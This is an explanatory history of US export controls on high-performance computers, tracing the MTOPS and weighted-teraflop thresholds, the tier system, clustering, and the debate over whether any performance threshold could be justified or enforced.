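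The Clinton administration raised the limits again in February 2000, August 2000 and January 2001. CCIA, a computer and communications trade association, welcomed the February increase as a "temporary reprieve" but complained about the 180-day wait. In August the administration dropped the separate limit for military buyers, thirteen months after the Pentagon had insisted on it. In January, ten days before leaving office, Clinton raised the tier 3 limit to 85,000 MTOPS and merged tiers 1 and 2.

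The notification level of 28,000 MTOPS applied for only twenty days, from 28 February to 20 March 2001, because Congress had shortened the wait for the next increase. The level then rose to 85,000 MTOPS, the same as the licence-exception limit. After that, the duty to give notice added little, since any computer fast enough to require notice already needed a licence.

Bush raised the MTOPS threshold for tier 3 countries only once, in January 2002. The increase was reportedly a response to Intel's new Itanium chip, because a server with 32 of them would rate about 190,000 MTOPS. Such servers were slow to arrive. GAO later surveyed ten companies and found only one that had a 32-chip Itanium system, IT World Canada reported.

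The limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS between January 1996 and January 2002, a factor of 27, or an average of one doubling about every 15 months. The limit for military buyers rose by a factor of 95 over the same period. Officials left the civilian limit unchanged until July 1999 and then raised it in large steps over the next thirty months, so the average pace is a poor guide to how the system worked.

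### Calls to abandon MTOPS

By early 2001 the policy had critics throughout Washington, but they disagreed about what should replace it. GAO concluded in December 2000 that MTOPS needed replacing and that controls on individual machines could not work because buyers could link uncontrolled computers together. Rather than choosing a replacement itself, it recommended that the Commerce Department convene a panel of experts to study the alternatives. It also recommended that the Defense Department work out how to counter any military gains that other countries made with American computers. Both departments said they were already studying these issues. GAO asked for evidence and received none, so it suggested that Congress require the work. GAO later recorded the panel recommendation as implemented.

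In February 2001, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, proposed relying on software controls. CSIS went furthest that spring, calling for the whole system to be abolished.

Clinton's officials had come close to the CSIS position. Wagner's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations* quotes their January 2001 statement that the administration "would prefer to remove most controls on computer hardware exports". They saw some value in still controlling software related to weapons and national security, and left the decision to Bush. A week later Colin Powell, Bush's choice for secretary of state, told senators that these computers were all over the world and that other countries would sell them if the United States did not.

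Clinton said he was keeping the controls because the 1998 act required them, and recommended that his successor ask Congress to repeal it. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have done so.

Supporters of the controls argued that the United States should not supply countries that threatened it, as Senator Jon Kyl had in a 2001 debate on export law. Many members of Congress also felt that presidents had raised the limits without properly explaining the risks. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under Clinton, thought the supporters were focusing on the wrong product. He told Wemple that computers "aren't a chokepoint" for nuclear weapons, unlike enriched uranium and centrifuges.

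The industry's commercial argument was stronger for exports in general than for China. In 2004 American companies sold $780 million of computers and components to China, 3 per cent of their exports of such goods. Repeal would have brought them little immediate revenue there, but they were also thinking of future sales.

### What ended and what stayed

The US government dismantled the system in stages. In January 2003 it removed most controls on general-purpose microprocessors, the main chips in ordinary computers and many phones, as the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed the previous year. Exports of chips above 6,500 MTOPS still needed a licence if they were going to countries it listed as supporting terrorism, or to military users in countries such as China and Russia. A civilian buyer in China could now import the chips without a licence, but a complete computer built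 from enough of them might still need one.

In December 2003 the control-list level for computers rose from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). All three limits, whose differences had made the rules so hard to follow, were now the same. Computers up to 190,000 MTOPS could go to tier 3 without a licence, a licence exception or advance notice.

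When weighted teraflops (WT) replaced MTOPS in 2006, the new limit of 0.75 WT was slightly looser than the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS. Every computer within the old limit was also below the new one, as were some that had exceeded the old one. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected licence applications for these computers to fall by about 90 per cent, but companies were already applying for so few that this meant only six fewer applications in the next six months.

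The 2006 rule also abolished the special control category for high-performance computers and deleted the section of the regulations on them. It dropped the Tier 4 label, but sales to Tier 4 countries remained under separate restrictions. Until 2006, the limit for computers going to countries that the United States listed as supporting terrorism was 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, a 1980s chip. Officials converted the 6 MTOPS limit to 0.00001 WT.

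Much of the control system survived, including tiers 1 and 3 and the licence exception, which was given a new name. Sellers still had to keep records and report on fast computers sent to tier 3 countries, and a company applying for a licence to sell one there had to submit a plan for safeguarding it. Any computer, whatever its speed, still needed a licence if the buyer would use it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for missiles. The government also kept tighter limits on the know-how for building computers than on the machines, with a control-list level of 0.04 WT for this technology.

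The MTOPS formula stayed in the rules for certain chips and chip technology after it was dropped from the rules for computers. In November 2007 the Commerce Department introduced gigaflops (billions of floating-point operations per second) as a new measure for processors, according to Intel.

### The limit since 2006

| In force | Control-list level (WT) | Agreed by Wassenaar members |
|---|---|---|
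| April 2006 | 0.75 | December 2005 |
| June 2011 | 1.5 | December 2009 |
| July 2012 | 3.0 | December 2011 |
| Between 2013 and 2016 | 8.0 | Probably 2013 |
| September 2016 | 12.5 | December 2015 |
| By early 2023 | 29 | – |
| March 2023 | 70 | December 2021 |

The 8.0-WT limit probably came from the agreement mentioned in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, which records an increase that year. The next figure comes from the bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

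Under the new measure, the limit still had to rise with the market, and government and industry had much the same argument as in the 1990s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) says the limit rose to 3.0 WT because ordinary processors with eight cores had arrived. The limit was raised in 2023 because large commercial servers, in demand for banking, health care and fraud detection, were approaching 29 WT.

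The limit rose from 0.75 to 70 WT in 17 years, a factor of 93. It doubled about every 31 months on average, roughly half the rate of the 1996–2002 increases. For a computer without vector processors, the limit rose from a peak speed of 2.5 teraflops to 233.

International agreement and American procedure both delayed increases in the threshold. Wassenaar members agreed on 1.5 WT in December 2009, but the United States adopted it only in June 2011, according to the Federal Register's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011). The 2021 agreement took effect after fifteen months. By then the members were trying to set the limit high enough for a few years' growth.

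The 1998 act still requires the American government to send Congress a justification and wait 60 days before changing the limit for tier 3 countries. The act still refers to "composite theoretical performance", the measure that the computer rules dropped in 2006. The Secretary of Commerce sent such a report in January 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The bureau expected that more than doubling the limit, to 70 WT, would not change the number of licence applications.

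## Why did ordinary hardware overtake the thresholds?

Ordinary computers overtook the limits because the industry raised performance in several ways at once, and the gains multiplied. Chipmakers made each processor faster, computer makers put more processors in each machine, and users linked machines together. Manufacturers also sold so many of these products, through so many dealers, that governments could not track them to their final users.

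### Faster chips

Supercomputer makers of the 1980s designed their own processors and built them in small numbers. In the early 1990s, workstation chips caught up with these processors. Workstations were powerful desktop computers for engineers and scientists. By 1995 a workstation with one processor was at least as fast as a single-processor Cray Y-MP, a supercomputer of the late 1980s, according to *Building on the Basics*. Workstation chips' clock rates had risen from about 20 megahertz in 1989 to between 200 and 300. The newer chips could also execute more than one instruction per clock cycle and made better use of cache, a small, fast memory that reduces the time a processor spends waiting for data.

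Commercial demand paid for this progress. Developing and manufacturing a new processor cost billions of dollars, and only personal computers and workstations sold well enough to recover the money. In the mid-1990s the personal computer market was worth about $75 billion and the workstation market about $30 billion, while sales of parallel computers and large multiprocessor servers came to $2.5 billion in 1994. Most makers of large parallel supercomputers therefore stopped designing processors and used workstation chips. Cray's T3D used Digital Equipment's Alpha chip, and IBM's SP2 used the same processors as IBM's workstations. Controlled machines now differed from uncontrolled ones mainly in the number of processors and the links between them.

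Chips kept improving quickly. In May 2000, the industry lobbyist Dan Hoydysh told a Senate committee that Intel's leading server chip had rated 1,167 MTOPS in March 1999, and that he expected its successor, the Itanium, to rate 5,622 MTOPS 18 months later (*Statement of Dan Hoydysh*, 2000). Hoydysh wanted looser controls, and the second figure was a forecast, but no one disputed that chips were getting faster.

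In 1996, a civilian buyer in China or Russia needed an American licence for any computer above 7,000 MTOPS. In 2004, most new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, so ordinary office equipment could exceed the old limit. The limit had by then risen to 190,000 MTOPS, far above a single desktop. Faster chips explain why old limits became obsolete, but not why governments found it so hard to keep the limit well above ordinary machines.

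### More processors in each machine

That distance shrank because ordinary manufacturers began to build parallel computers. Silicon Graphics sold the first workstation with several processors in 1988. Sun Microsystems followed in 1992, and by 1995 every workstation maker had one. The processors shared a single memory and operating system, so most programs could use extra processors without changes. Most of these machines had 4 to 16 processors, but the largest Silicon Graphics Challenge had 36 and the Cray CS6400 had 64. *Building on the Basics* estimates that their performance grew about a hundredfold in three years.

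Businesses bought multiprocessor computers to process transactions and search databases, and many bought a small version first and expanded it later. In March 1994 a Silicon Graphics PowerChallenge cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen. To upgrade a typical machine, the owner switched it off, inserted new processor boards and restarted it, though the CS6400 could accept new processors while running. A company could therefore export a small machine below the limit, and the buyer could expand it into one that would have needed a licence.

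Manufacturers might never find out that a customer had added processors to a machine. Their own engineers had serviced older supercomputers and could see how customers were using them, but customers who did their own upgrades needed those engineers less. The main obstacle for a foreign buyer who wanted a faster computer was the price of the extra processors.

GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) describes a computer with four processor slots but only one processor installed. It would probably need no licence, and the buyer could fill the other slots with chips that needed none either. Some experts proposed rating each computer as if all its slots were full. Critics replied that buyers could still link several machines together, and that newer chips might fit the old slots and make the rating wrong.

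The table shows the ratings, in MTOPS, Hoydysh gave for servers with Intel chips. The figures for the Itanium and the 750-megahertz chip were projections.

| Chip | One processor | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium III Xeon, 550 megahertz | 1,300 | 2,400 | 4,600 | 9,000 |
| Pentium III Xeon, 750 megahertz | 1,750 | 3,250 | 6,250 | 12,250 |
| Itanium | 5,622 | Just under 12,000 | Just under 24,000 | – |

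The limits set in 2000 were only slightly above the fastest of these servers. In February the Clinton administration announced a notification level of 12,500 MTOPS, when the 750-megahertz server with eight processors was expected to rate 12,250. In August it chose 28,000 MTOPS. According to GAO, officials expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year. They were apparently choosing limits just above the next generation of business servers, which meant each limit would last about as long as that generation.

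The market research firm Gartner, as quoted by Hoydysh, forecast that manufacturers would sell many of these machines in 2000: 4.3 million computers with room for two processors, over 500,000 with room for four and over 125,000 with room for eight. Many would presumably ship with some processor slots empty.

### Linking ordinary machines

Clustering let buyers get round the limits without buying a large computer. They connected ordinary workstations or personal computers over a network and divided a problem among them. In the mid-1990s they could use Ethernet, the standard office network, and download coordinating software such as Parallel Virtual Machine for free. Many organisations already owned the computers, which sat idle at night and at weekends. Export officials had nothing to refuse because every part was on general sale.

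In May 1999 the Commerce Department's technical advisory committee reported that users had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed the figure the following February. Livermore estimated that linking the computers added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. In August 2000 Clinton announced a limit of 28,000 MTOPS, less than half what clusters had reached. GAO criticised him for not telling Congress that clusters had already exceeded that limit.

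GAO's comparison using the 70,000-MTOPS figure was fair for problems that suit clusters, but it overstated their lead for harder ones. No approved method existed for rating a cluster, and GAO itself warned against multiplying one computer's rating by the number of processors, because that ignores the time processors spend distributing work and exchanging results. Livermore estimated that clusters performed at best about a third as well as the leading parallel supercomputers. If that ratio holds for machines with the same total rating, a 70,000-MTOPS cluster would do about as much work as a single 23,000-MTOPS machine, which was below the new limit.

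How well a cluster performs compared with a supercomputer depends on how often its processors need each other's results. In a weather forecast, each processor might calculate conditions over one region, then need its neighbours' results before the next step. The networks in most clusters of 1995 were 10 to 100 times worse than a supercomputer's internal links, both in how much data they carried and in how long a message took to arrive, so on such problems the processors spent much of their time waiting. Clusters did well when processors could work on separate pieces and combine the results at the end, as in image analysis or in repeating one calculation on many sets of data.

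*Building on the Basics* reports test results collected by Timothy Mattson of Intel. Clusters beat one processor of a Cray C90 supercomputer on several problems, including molecular simulation and seismic signal processing, but adding more machines usually helped little beyond the first 8 to 12. Clusters could not compete on weather prediction, shallow-water models and some large systems of equations. The Stanford researchers therefore excluded clusters when they estimated what governments could control, and used multiprocessor machines instead, although they accepted that most clusters were uncontrollable.

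Better networks could change the result. The same report describes a modelling exercise on the movement of chemicals in the air over Los Angeles, in which a cluster of 256 workstations outperformed a 16-processor Cray C90 and a 256-processor Intel supercomputer. The individual workstations were already good enough, but the cluster outperformed the other machines only when it had a fast network, efficient messaging software and a file system that could serve many machines at once.

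Staff at Los Alamos told GAO that people in China, India and elsewhere knew how to build a cluster, but that running one was harder. A laboratory has to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between computers, disks and archives. American laboratories paid computer companies to support this work. Without the companies' software, staff had to do it by hand. Livermore thought this would be much less of a problem in countries such as China and India, which had plenty of skilled people at low wages.

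By 2000 Livermore considered effective clusters dramatically easier to build than they had been three years earlier. The software that joined the computers was widely available, and programming a cluster was much like programming other parallel machines. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, by January 2006 clustering had become the most common form of parallel processing and had sharply reduced the cost of computing. This shows that clusters were good enough for most users, but they may still have lagged on some problems, and it is unclear how much of Livermore's threefold gap remained.

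The distinction between clusters and traditional supercomputers had also blurred. IBM's SP2 supercomputer grew out of a cluster of workstations, to which IBM added its own high-speed switch. Such a purpose-built cluster resembled a traditional supercomputer much more than office computers on Ethernet did, so the success of clusters in general is weak evidence of what the cheapest ones could do.

Some work still needed a traditional machine. Members of the advisory committee and a Defense Department official told GAO that clusters might not suit problems that users could not split among several computers, or battlefield systems that needed answers very quickly. The Pentagon was considering separate controls on supercomputers with specialised processors and very fast access to memory. Industry experts put that market at about 300 machines a year, which was small enough to monitor.

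### Too many machines to track

A performance limit works only if governments and sellers can find out where the machines go. Controllability is the extent to which they can track a product and keep it from forbidden users at a tolerable cost. *Building on the Basics* lists six main factors that affect it. The table compares a traditional Cray supercomputer with the multiprocessor workstations and servers of 1995 on each factor.

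| Factor | Traditional Cray supercomputer | Multiprocessor workstation or server |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Large, often with liquid cooling and a special power supply | Fits on a desk or in a rack, with no special room |
| Number in use | Small production runs | Thousands, with tens of thousands expected |
| Price | Up to tens of millions of dollars | Often $100,000 to $200,000 for the smallest version |
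| Scalability | Maker usually involved in large changes | Owner can add processors |
| Sales channel | Direct from the maker | Often through dealers and other resellers |
| Age and resale | New models every two to four years | New models every 18 to 24 months, and a large second-hand market soon after |

A manufacturer can easily keep track of a dozen computers. Companies' estimates of when tracking became difficult ranged from about 200 machines to several thousand. Resellers made tracking harder because no single firm followed the product from the factory to the user. Digital Equipment sold all its models through dealers and other intermediaries, and dealt directly only with large corporate customers.

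In 1995 Cray and Silicon Graphics were still confident that they knew where nearly all their multiprocessor machines were. But they could not know how many processors the owners had since added, so control over the machines' performance had failed before control over their location.

Resale also made it harder to control where computers ended up. The Stanford researchers assumed that a workstation or server became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, when many were in use and a second-hand trade had begun. By then its replacement was usually on sale. They estimated that the fastest uncontrollable computers rated 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and would reach about 7,500 by 1997 and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade.

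Their forecasts had mixed success. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Advances in Computer Technology Make Export Controls More Difficult* (1998) says they correctly predicted that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. But at an October 1999 hearing, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (2000), Gary Milhollin said that machines of 7,000 MTOPS were still not widely available. Milhollin ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control and favoured strict limits. Hoydysh said at the same hearing that Fujitsu planned to ship servers that year with room for eight processors and a rating of 9,000 MTOPS. Judged by ordinary servers, the higher forecast seems to have been about two years too early.

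Milhollin also disputed that the controls were impractical. He said exporters were sending the Commerce Department only three or four notices a day about sales to tier 3 countries, and that even twice as many would be easy to handle. The reviews led officials to require licence applications for 101 of the exports proposed between February 1998 and March 1999, about one in nine, mostly because they suspected a link to military or weapons work.

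His argument was strong for sales where the exporter knew the buyer. Finding out what happened after delivery was harder. By November 1998 Commerce had checked 104 of the 390 computers it had to inspect from that financial year. Almost two-thirds of the rest were in China, which had not allowed such checks before June 1998. The number of notices also left out sales that companies never attempted. Hoydysh told the committee that many products passed through several distributors, so the manufacturer could not meet the requirement to name the final user in advance. Some companies gave up sales, and others removed features to bring a computer below the limit.

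A follow-up study for the Defense and Commerce departments, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before. That seems fair for the late 1990s, when governments could still control a few large machines but the performance gap between those and ordinary servers was shrinking.

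### The Power Mac G4 and the PlayStation 2

Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, in September 1999. According to Hoydysh's testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, it was the first single-processor personal computer to exceed 2,000 MTOPS, at about 2,700. In the popular version of the story, the US government classed the computer as a weapon and banned its export. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* also describes a ban.

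The actual rule was milder. Selling a computer of that speed to a military buyer in a tier 3 country required a licence, but selling one to a civilian buyer there required only the usual ten days' notice, unless a government department objected.

Even so, Hoydysh later said that Apple had been unable to sell the G4 in more than 50 countries until the government's new level took effect in early 2000. IBM had a similar problem with its Aptiva personal computers. Hoydysh overstated the law's restrictions, but his claim was closer to the truth for a product that shops sold from stock. A separate notice and a ten-day wait might be tolerable for a million-dollar server, but not for a desktop computer whose maker did not know who would buy it.

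The G4's rating probably exaggerated its value for weapons work, because MTOPS counted multimedia instructions. Tom's Hardware lists the 400-megahertz model at 0.8 to 3.2 gigaflops, and the lower figure is likely the better guide to its speed in scientific simulation.

Even some supporters of strict controls saw no point in restricting desktops. Stephen Bryen, who had run the Pentagon's technology security agency, told the House Armed Services Committee that such controls were "simply not going to work". He wanted officials to focus on machines with tens or hundreds of processors and very fast links between processors and memory. He also wanted them to find a better way than MTOPS to identify those machines.

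Japan had a similar problem in April 2000, when its trade ministry required special permits to export Sony's PlayStation 2 games console. The Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* cited Japanese newspaper reports that parts of the console could process images quickly enough to be useful in missile guidance. The rule applied to exports worth more than $472, so a traveller could take one $376 console out of Japan freely but needed a permit for two. Violators faced up to five years in prison.

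*Loosened Controls* (Hong, 2000) reported that the ministry had already required a permit in March because of the console's encryption technology. The PlayStation 2 shows that rules for military goods could apply to a game console, but it is weaker evidence about thresholds than the G4 because none of these accounts mentions a limit on computing speed.

The restrictions had little effect on Sony's business. The company told the Los Angeles Times that it expected to receive an export permit, while Widescreen Review reported that its games subsidiary already had permission to ship to Europe and the United States. Company officials described the rules as little more than extra paperwork. Within days the ministry simplified the procedure. DVD Review's *Do they know what they want?* quotes the trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, as saying, "It is, after all, a general-purpose product." By then Sony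 had sold 1.4 million of the consoles in Japan.

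## What would have justified a threshold?

The spread of ordinary hardware made thresholds hard to enforce, but that didn't settle whether they were worth enforcing. For decades the US government had controlled computers without a rigorous study of which military work depended on them. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart tried to provide one in *Building on the Basics*, which the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned before they revised the limits in 1996. The study proposed a test of whether any threshold made sense and, if so, roughly where to set it.

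The test has three premises:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers. Without one, a state cannot solve them, or can solve only a much poorer version.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on these problems.
3. High-performance computers have features that let governments control them.

There is no reason to control better computers if ordinary ones can do all the important military work, or if no rival can use the results. A country that designs an advanced fighter on a supercomputer, for example, gains little if its factories cannot build the aircraft. Even a well-justified threshold will not work if governments cannot control the machines. Rivals then get the computers by other routes at modest cost, exporters lose sales, and other export controls lose credibility.

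The researchers believed that all three premises held during the Cold War, when few companies built fast computers and the main rivals had able scientists and large weapons programmes. They described how each premise could fail later. Cheap computers might become powerful enough for the most demanding military work, or engineers on shrinking budgets might give up the work that needed the most expensive machines. The countries with the necessary skills might stop being rivals. Manufacturers might stop building specialised supercomputers and instead assemble large machines from parts that anyone could buy.

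The researchers derived two bounds, both in MTOPS, from the premises about military need and control. A threshold below the lower bound would restrict machines that rivals can get anyway. A threshold above the upper bound would allow the export of a machine that rivals need for important work. The researchers derived no number from the premise about rivals' abilities, but treated it as a condition to check beforehand and left the checking mainly to foreign-policy officials and the intelligence agencies.

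### The lower bound

The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that a rival can get despite the controls. To set it, the researchers used the faster of two machines, the most powerful one that Western governments could not control and the most powerful one that rivals had already built or imported.

In 1995 the rivals' own machines were well behind. Soviet engineers could not make fast processors, so they had combined many slow ones since the 1960s. Their most powerful computer to go into series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, reached 94 Mflops. China's Galaxy-II, which passed its official tests in 1992, reached 400 Mflops. India's Param 8600, also from 1992, used imported chips and had a theoretical peak of 1,500 Mflops with 64 processors. These countries had hoped to keep up with the West by combining processors, but they lost that advantage when Western workstation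 makers began combining faster ones.

The bound therefore came from Western multiprocessor machines such as the Silicon Graphics Challenge and the Cray CS6400. The researchers had assumed that such machines would stay controllable for two years, but admitted that they might not. Manufacturers often made 70 to 90 per cent of a workstation's lifetime sales in the first two years, so some models might become uncontrollable after only one. That would bring every rise in the lower bound forward by a year.

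### The upper bound

The upper bound depends on what military work requires. Suppose the lower bound is 4,200 MTOPS and three important applications need at least 3,000, 7,400 and 10,000 MTOPS. Rivals can already get a computer fast enough for the first, so controls can no longer prevent it. Controls can still prevent the other two, but a threshold above 7,400 would let rivals buy a computer fast enough for the second. The upper bound is therefore 7,400, the requirement of the least demanding application above the lower bound.

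The researchers reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications and interviewed engineers on a few of them. They asked each engineer to name the least powerful computer that would do the job, which was often much slower than the one in use. Lockheed's specialists estimated that a 0.8-MTOPS VAX minicomputer would have been just enough to design the F-117A stealth aircraft. Designers of the later F-22 fighter used a 958-MTOPS Cray because it saved money overall, though a 189-MTOPS mainframe could probably have done the work.

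The table gives the researchers' figures for some of the more demanding applications.

| Military work | Computer in use in 1995 (MTOPS) | Least that would do (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Designing one candidate for a new strike aircraft | 4,864 | 3,485 |
| Spotting cruise missiles from a ship by infrared | 8,980 (for development) | About 7,400 |
| Making maps from radar images in time for combat | 2,000–4,600 (for development) | 8,000 |
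| Modelling the sea bed for shallow-water sonar | Typically 21,125 | 8,000–9,600 |
| Military weather forecasts with 45-km resolution | 10,625 | About 10,000 |

Many of these minimums depend on a deadline. A ship has seconds to detect an incoming missile, so a slow computer is useless there, but designers can usually wait. One American team developing sensors to find submarines ran its calculations overnight on a machine of 2,000 to 4,600 MTOPS. A group of linked workstations would have taken up to two weeks and given less accurate results, which the team considered unacceptable. A rival with less money and more patience might have accepted the delay and lower accuracy, so the American figure may overstate what a rival needed. The researchers also noted that scientists with poor computers are often said to write better algorithms to compensate.

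The minimum for a problem of fixed size falls over time or stays the same. Better algorithms, models and system software get the same answer from fewer operations and less memory, and once one computer has solved a problem, any comparable machine can solve it too. Meanwhile, the lower bound rises, so it eventually overtakes each application's requirement. After that, controls on hardware cannot deny a rival that application.

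Faster computers let people attempt larger problems, so new applications keep appearing at the top of the performance range. In weather forecasting, for example, a workstation of about 200 MTOPS could in 1995 run a global model that divided the world into squares 120 kilometres across. Forecasts for military operations used 45-kilometre squares and needed more than 10,000 MTOPS. The forecasters hoped to reach 5 kilometres routinely, and sometimes 1 kilometre, with a machine rated at well over 100,000 MTOPS. Commanders can use a finer forecast for decisions that a coarser one could not inform, so the researchers counted each version as a separate application. Some military work may always need computers above the lower bound, but no single application can justify a threshold for long.

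### The 1995 calculation

The researchers plotted the requirements of about 600 applications against a public list of the world's 500 most powerful computers. They set the lower bound for a threshold at the speed of the fastest computers that governments could not control, which they estimated at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. At least 250 of the listed computers exceeded the 1995 figure, so governments could still control some machines.

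About two-thirds of the military research and development applications were already below the bound, so they could run on computers whose export could not be controlled. Many needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. The researchers concluded that neither of the two traditional reasons for computer controls could still justify a threshold. A state could design a first-generation nuclear weapon with less than 1,500 MTOPS, and codebreakers could divide their work among many ordinary machines.

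The best remaining case for a threshold came from a few research programmes and the computers that armed forces used in the field. Nearly all the field applications that the researchers examined needed at least 7,000 MTOPS, and most needed 10,000 or more. Linked workstations often could not replace these computers, because they needed too much space and power for an aircraft or ship and coped badly with vibration. The evidence that research programmes clustered near 7,000 MTOPS was weaker, since only about 5 per cent of the weapons programmes above the lower bound needed between 7,000 and 8,000.

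A government could pick a threshold between the bounds in several ways. It could set the threshold just above the lower bound, to control everything it was able to control. It could raise the threshold to the speed that the least demanding important application required, since a lower one would protect nothing extra. Or it could go higher still and stop protecting a few applications in return for more exports. The researchers thought the ideal threshold was just above a speed at which companies sold many computers and just below one that many military applications required, but they warned that such a point might not exist.

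They considered four ranges for the actual decision.

| Threshold (MTOPS) | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| 4,200–5,000 | Controls all that can be controlled, and gives officials a chance to look closely at individual sales | Out of date in 1996, and open to constant dispute over linked workstations |
| 5,000–7,000 | Gives up very few applications that 4,000 had not already given up; at 7,000, clearly workable through 1996 | Overtaken in 1997 |
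| 7,000–10,000 | Frees more exports | Gives up sonar development, radar mapping and missile detection too early |
| 10,000–15,000 | Frees still more exports | Also gives up military weather forecasting, drones and simulations of nuclear blasts |

A threshold of 7,000 would have done little for exporters at first, because companies had sold only a few tens of machines at that level worldwide, for several million dollars each. But the researchers expected prices to fall below a million dollars within one to three years, and demand to rise sharply.

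The Clinton administration chose 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in tier 3, at the top of the second range. Its limit of 2,000 for military buyers did not come from the test. The researchers already considered computers twice that fast uncontrollable, and officials could not explain to GAO how they chose the figure. The researchers also advised recalculating at least every twelve months, because they did not trust their projections for much longer than that, but the administration kept the civilian limit in place for three and a half years.

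### How the forecast turned out

The forecast for 1997 was less speculative than it seems. Because it assumed a two-year delay, the machines that would set the lower bound in 1997 were already coming onto the market in 1995, and the researchers knew how fast they were. They did not know whether exports of those machines would really be impossible to control by 1997.

The Bureau of Export Administration based its favourable verdict of 1998 on a target of 2,000 MTOPS, which was easier than the one the researchers had set themselves. Export records give a better check. GAO found that American companies exported 3,967 computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more between January 1996 and September 1997. About 85 per cent of them rated between 2,000 and 5,000, roughly 600 were faster, and only 56 exceeded 13,000. Governments had probably lost track of computers below 5,000 MTOPS by 1997, judging by the manufacturers'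 estimates of when tracking became difficult. The evidence that they had lost track of computers up to 7,500 is much weaker, although the records leave out sales within the United States and smaller machines that their owners could expand.

The forecast of 16,000 MTOPS before the end of the decade also looks early if applied to ordinary business servers. The researchers meant the largest multiprocessor machines, which were faster but rarer and easier to track.

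In 1998, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer repeated the exercise in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* and were less confident that the test still produced a useful threshold. They found plenty of military work that used fast computers but had more trouble finding work that met all three premises strongly. The work had to be extremely important, a country of concern had to be likely to pursue it effectively, and the loss of a controllable computer had to set the work back severely.

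The researchers concluded that controls were weaker but still viable, which understates the change from 1995. In 1995 they had accepted the premise about military need because some demanding applications existed, and had largely assumed that rivals would pursue them. Once they asked whether a particular rival would pursue a particular application, and how much a control would delay it, they were left with few good examples.

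### What could rivals do with the machines?

Critics of the 1995 study focused on what it had not measured. In September 1998, GAO told a Senate subcommittee that the study had two main faults. It gave no empirical evidence that computers below a given speed were uncontrollable, and it described only American uses of fast computers, although the government had asked the researchers to assess what countries of concern could do with them.

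The complaint about evidence was fair. The researchers' idea of control depended on a tolerable cost, which they never estimated, and they acknowledged that officials, companies and users would disagree about what was tolerable. For most of the factors that affected control, they gave no clear point at which control failed. The lower bound was therefore an informed judgement, although its precise figures made it look more like a measurement.

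GAO was also right that the study lacked a proper assessment of rivals, though the government was more to blame for that than the researchers. The researchers included a general table of several countries' capabilities and argued from public information that some of those countries could use the machines. Goodman told GAO that the government did not collect the data needed for a better assessment. At a Senate hearing on the day GAO's report came out, GAO associate director Harold Johnson accepted that only the government could have provided the information, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999).

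A former Pentagon official told GAO that the Defense Department did no threat assessment because nobody had asked for one. Officials had other material, including an intelligence ranking of countries by their general weapons activities and a technical study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. According to GAO's staff, none of it examined how a particular country would use a fast computer. The National Security Council refused GAO's request for the analysis behind the final decision.

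The Defense Department insisted that it had taken the risks into account. Under questioning from Senator Carl Levin, Johnson agreed that officials had considered some of them when they sorted countries into tiers, but he said GAO had found no study of what individual countries might do with the machines. Senator Fred Thompson suggested that commercial interests lay behind the Stanford study, a charge GAO did not make.

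In 1999, the House inquiry into technology transfers to China reported much the same criticism. Critics objected to the study's methods and lack of evidence, and complained that the government had loosened the limits without knowing enough about how rivals would use the computers. But the inquiry itself had little information on how China used them for military work.

In June 1998, two and a half years after the new limits took effect, the Energy Department completed the one assessment that looked at individual countries. It covered only nuclear weapons. GAO reported that the government had still not worked out how rivals might use the computers for any other military purpose, or what speeds they would need. The department found that China stood to gain the most, particularly under a test ban. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS now that they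 had data from their tests of May 1998.

These findings show why the test needs both bounds. For India and Pakistan, the department had identified a serious use at a definite speed, but the Stanford researchers had considered computers of that speed uncontrollable since 1995. If the researchers were right, no one could have enforced a threshold low enough to prevent that use.

GAO did not accept that such computers were beyond control. It applied the legal test of foreign availability, which is met when buyers can get comparable goods outside the United States, without restriction and in large enough quantities to defeat the control. It found that tier 3 countries had no ready supply of computers above 2,000 MTOPS. American companies dominated the market, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. China's own machines probably reached about 2,500 MTOPS and India's about 2,000, while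 Russia had apparently never built one above 2,000.

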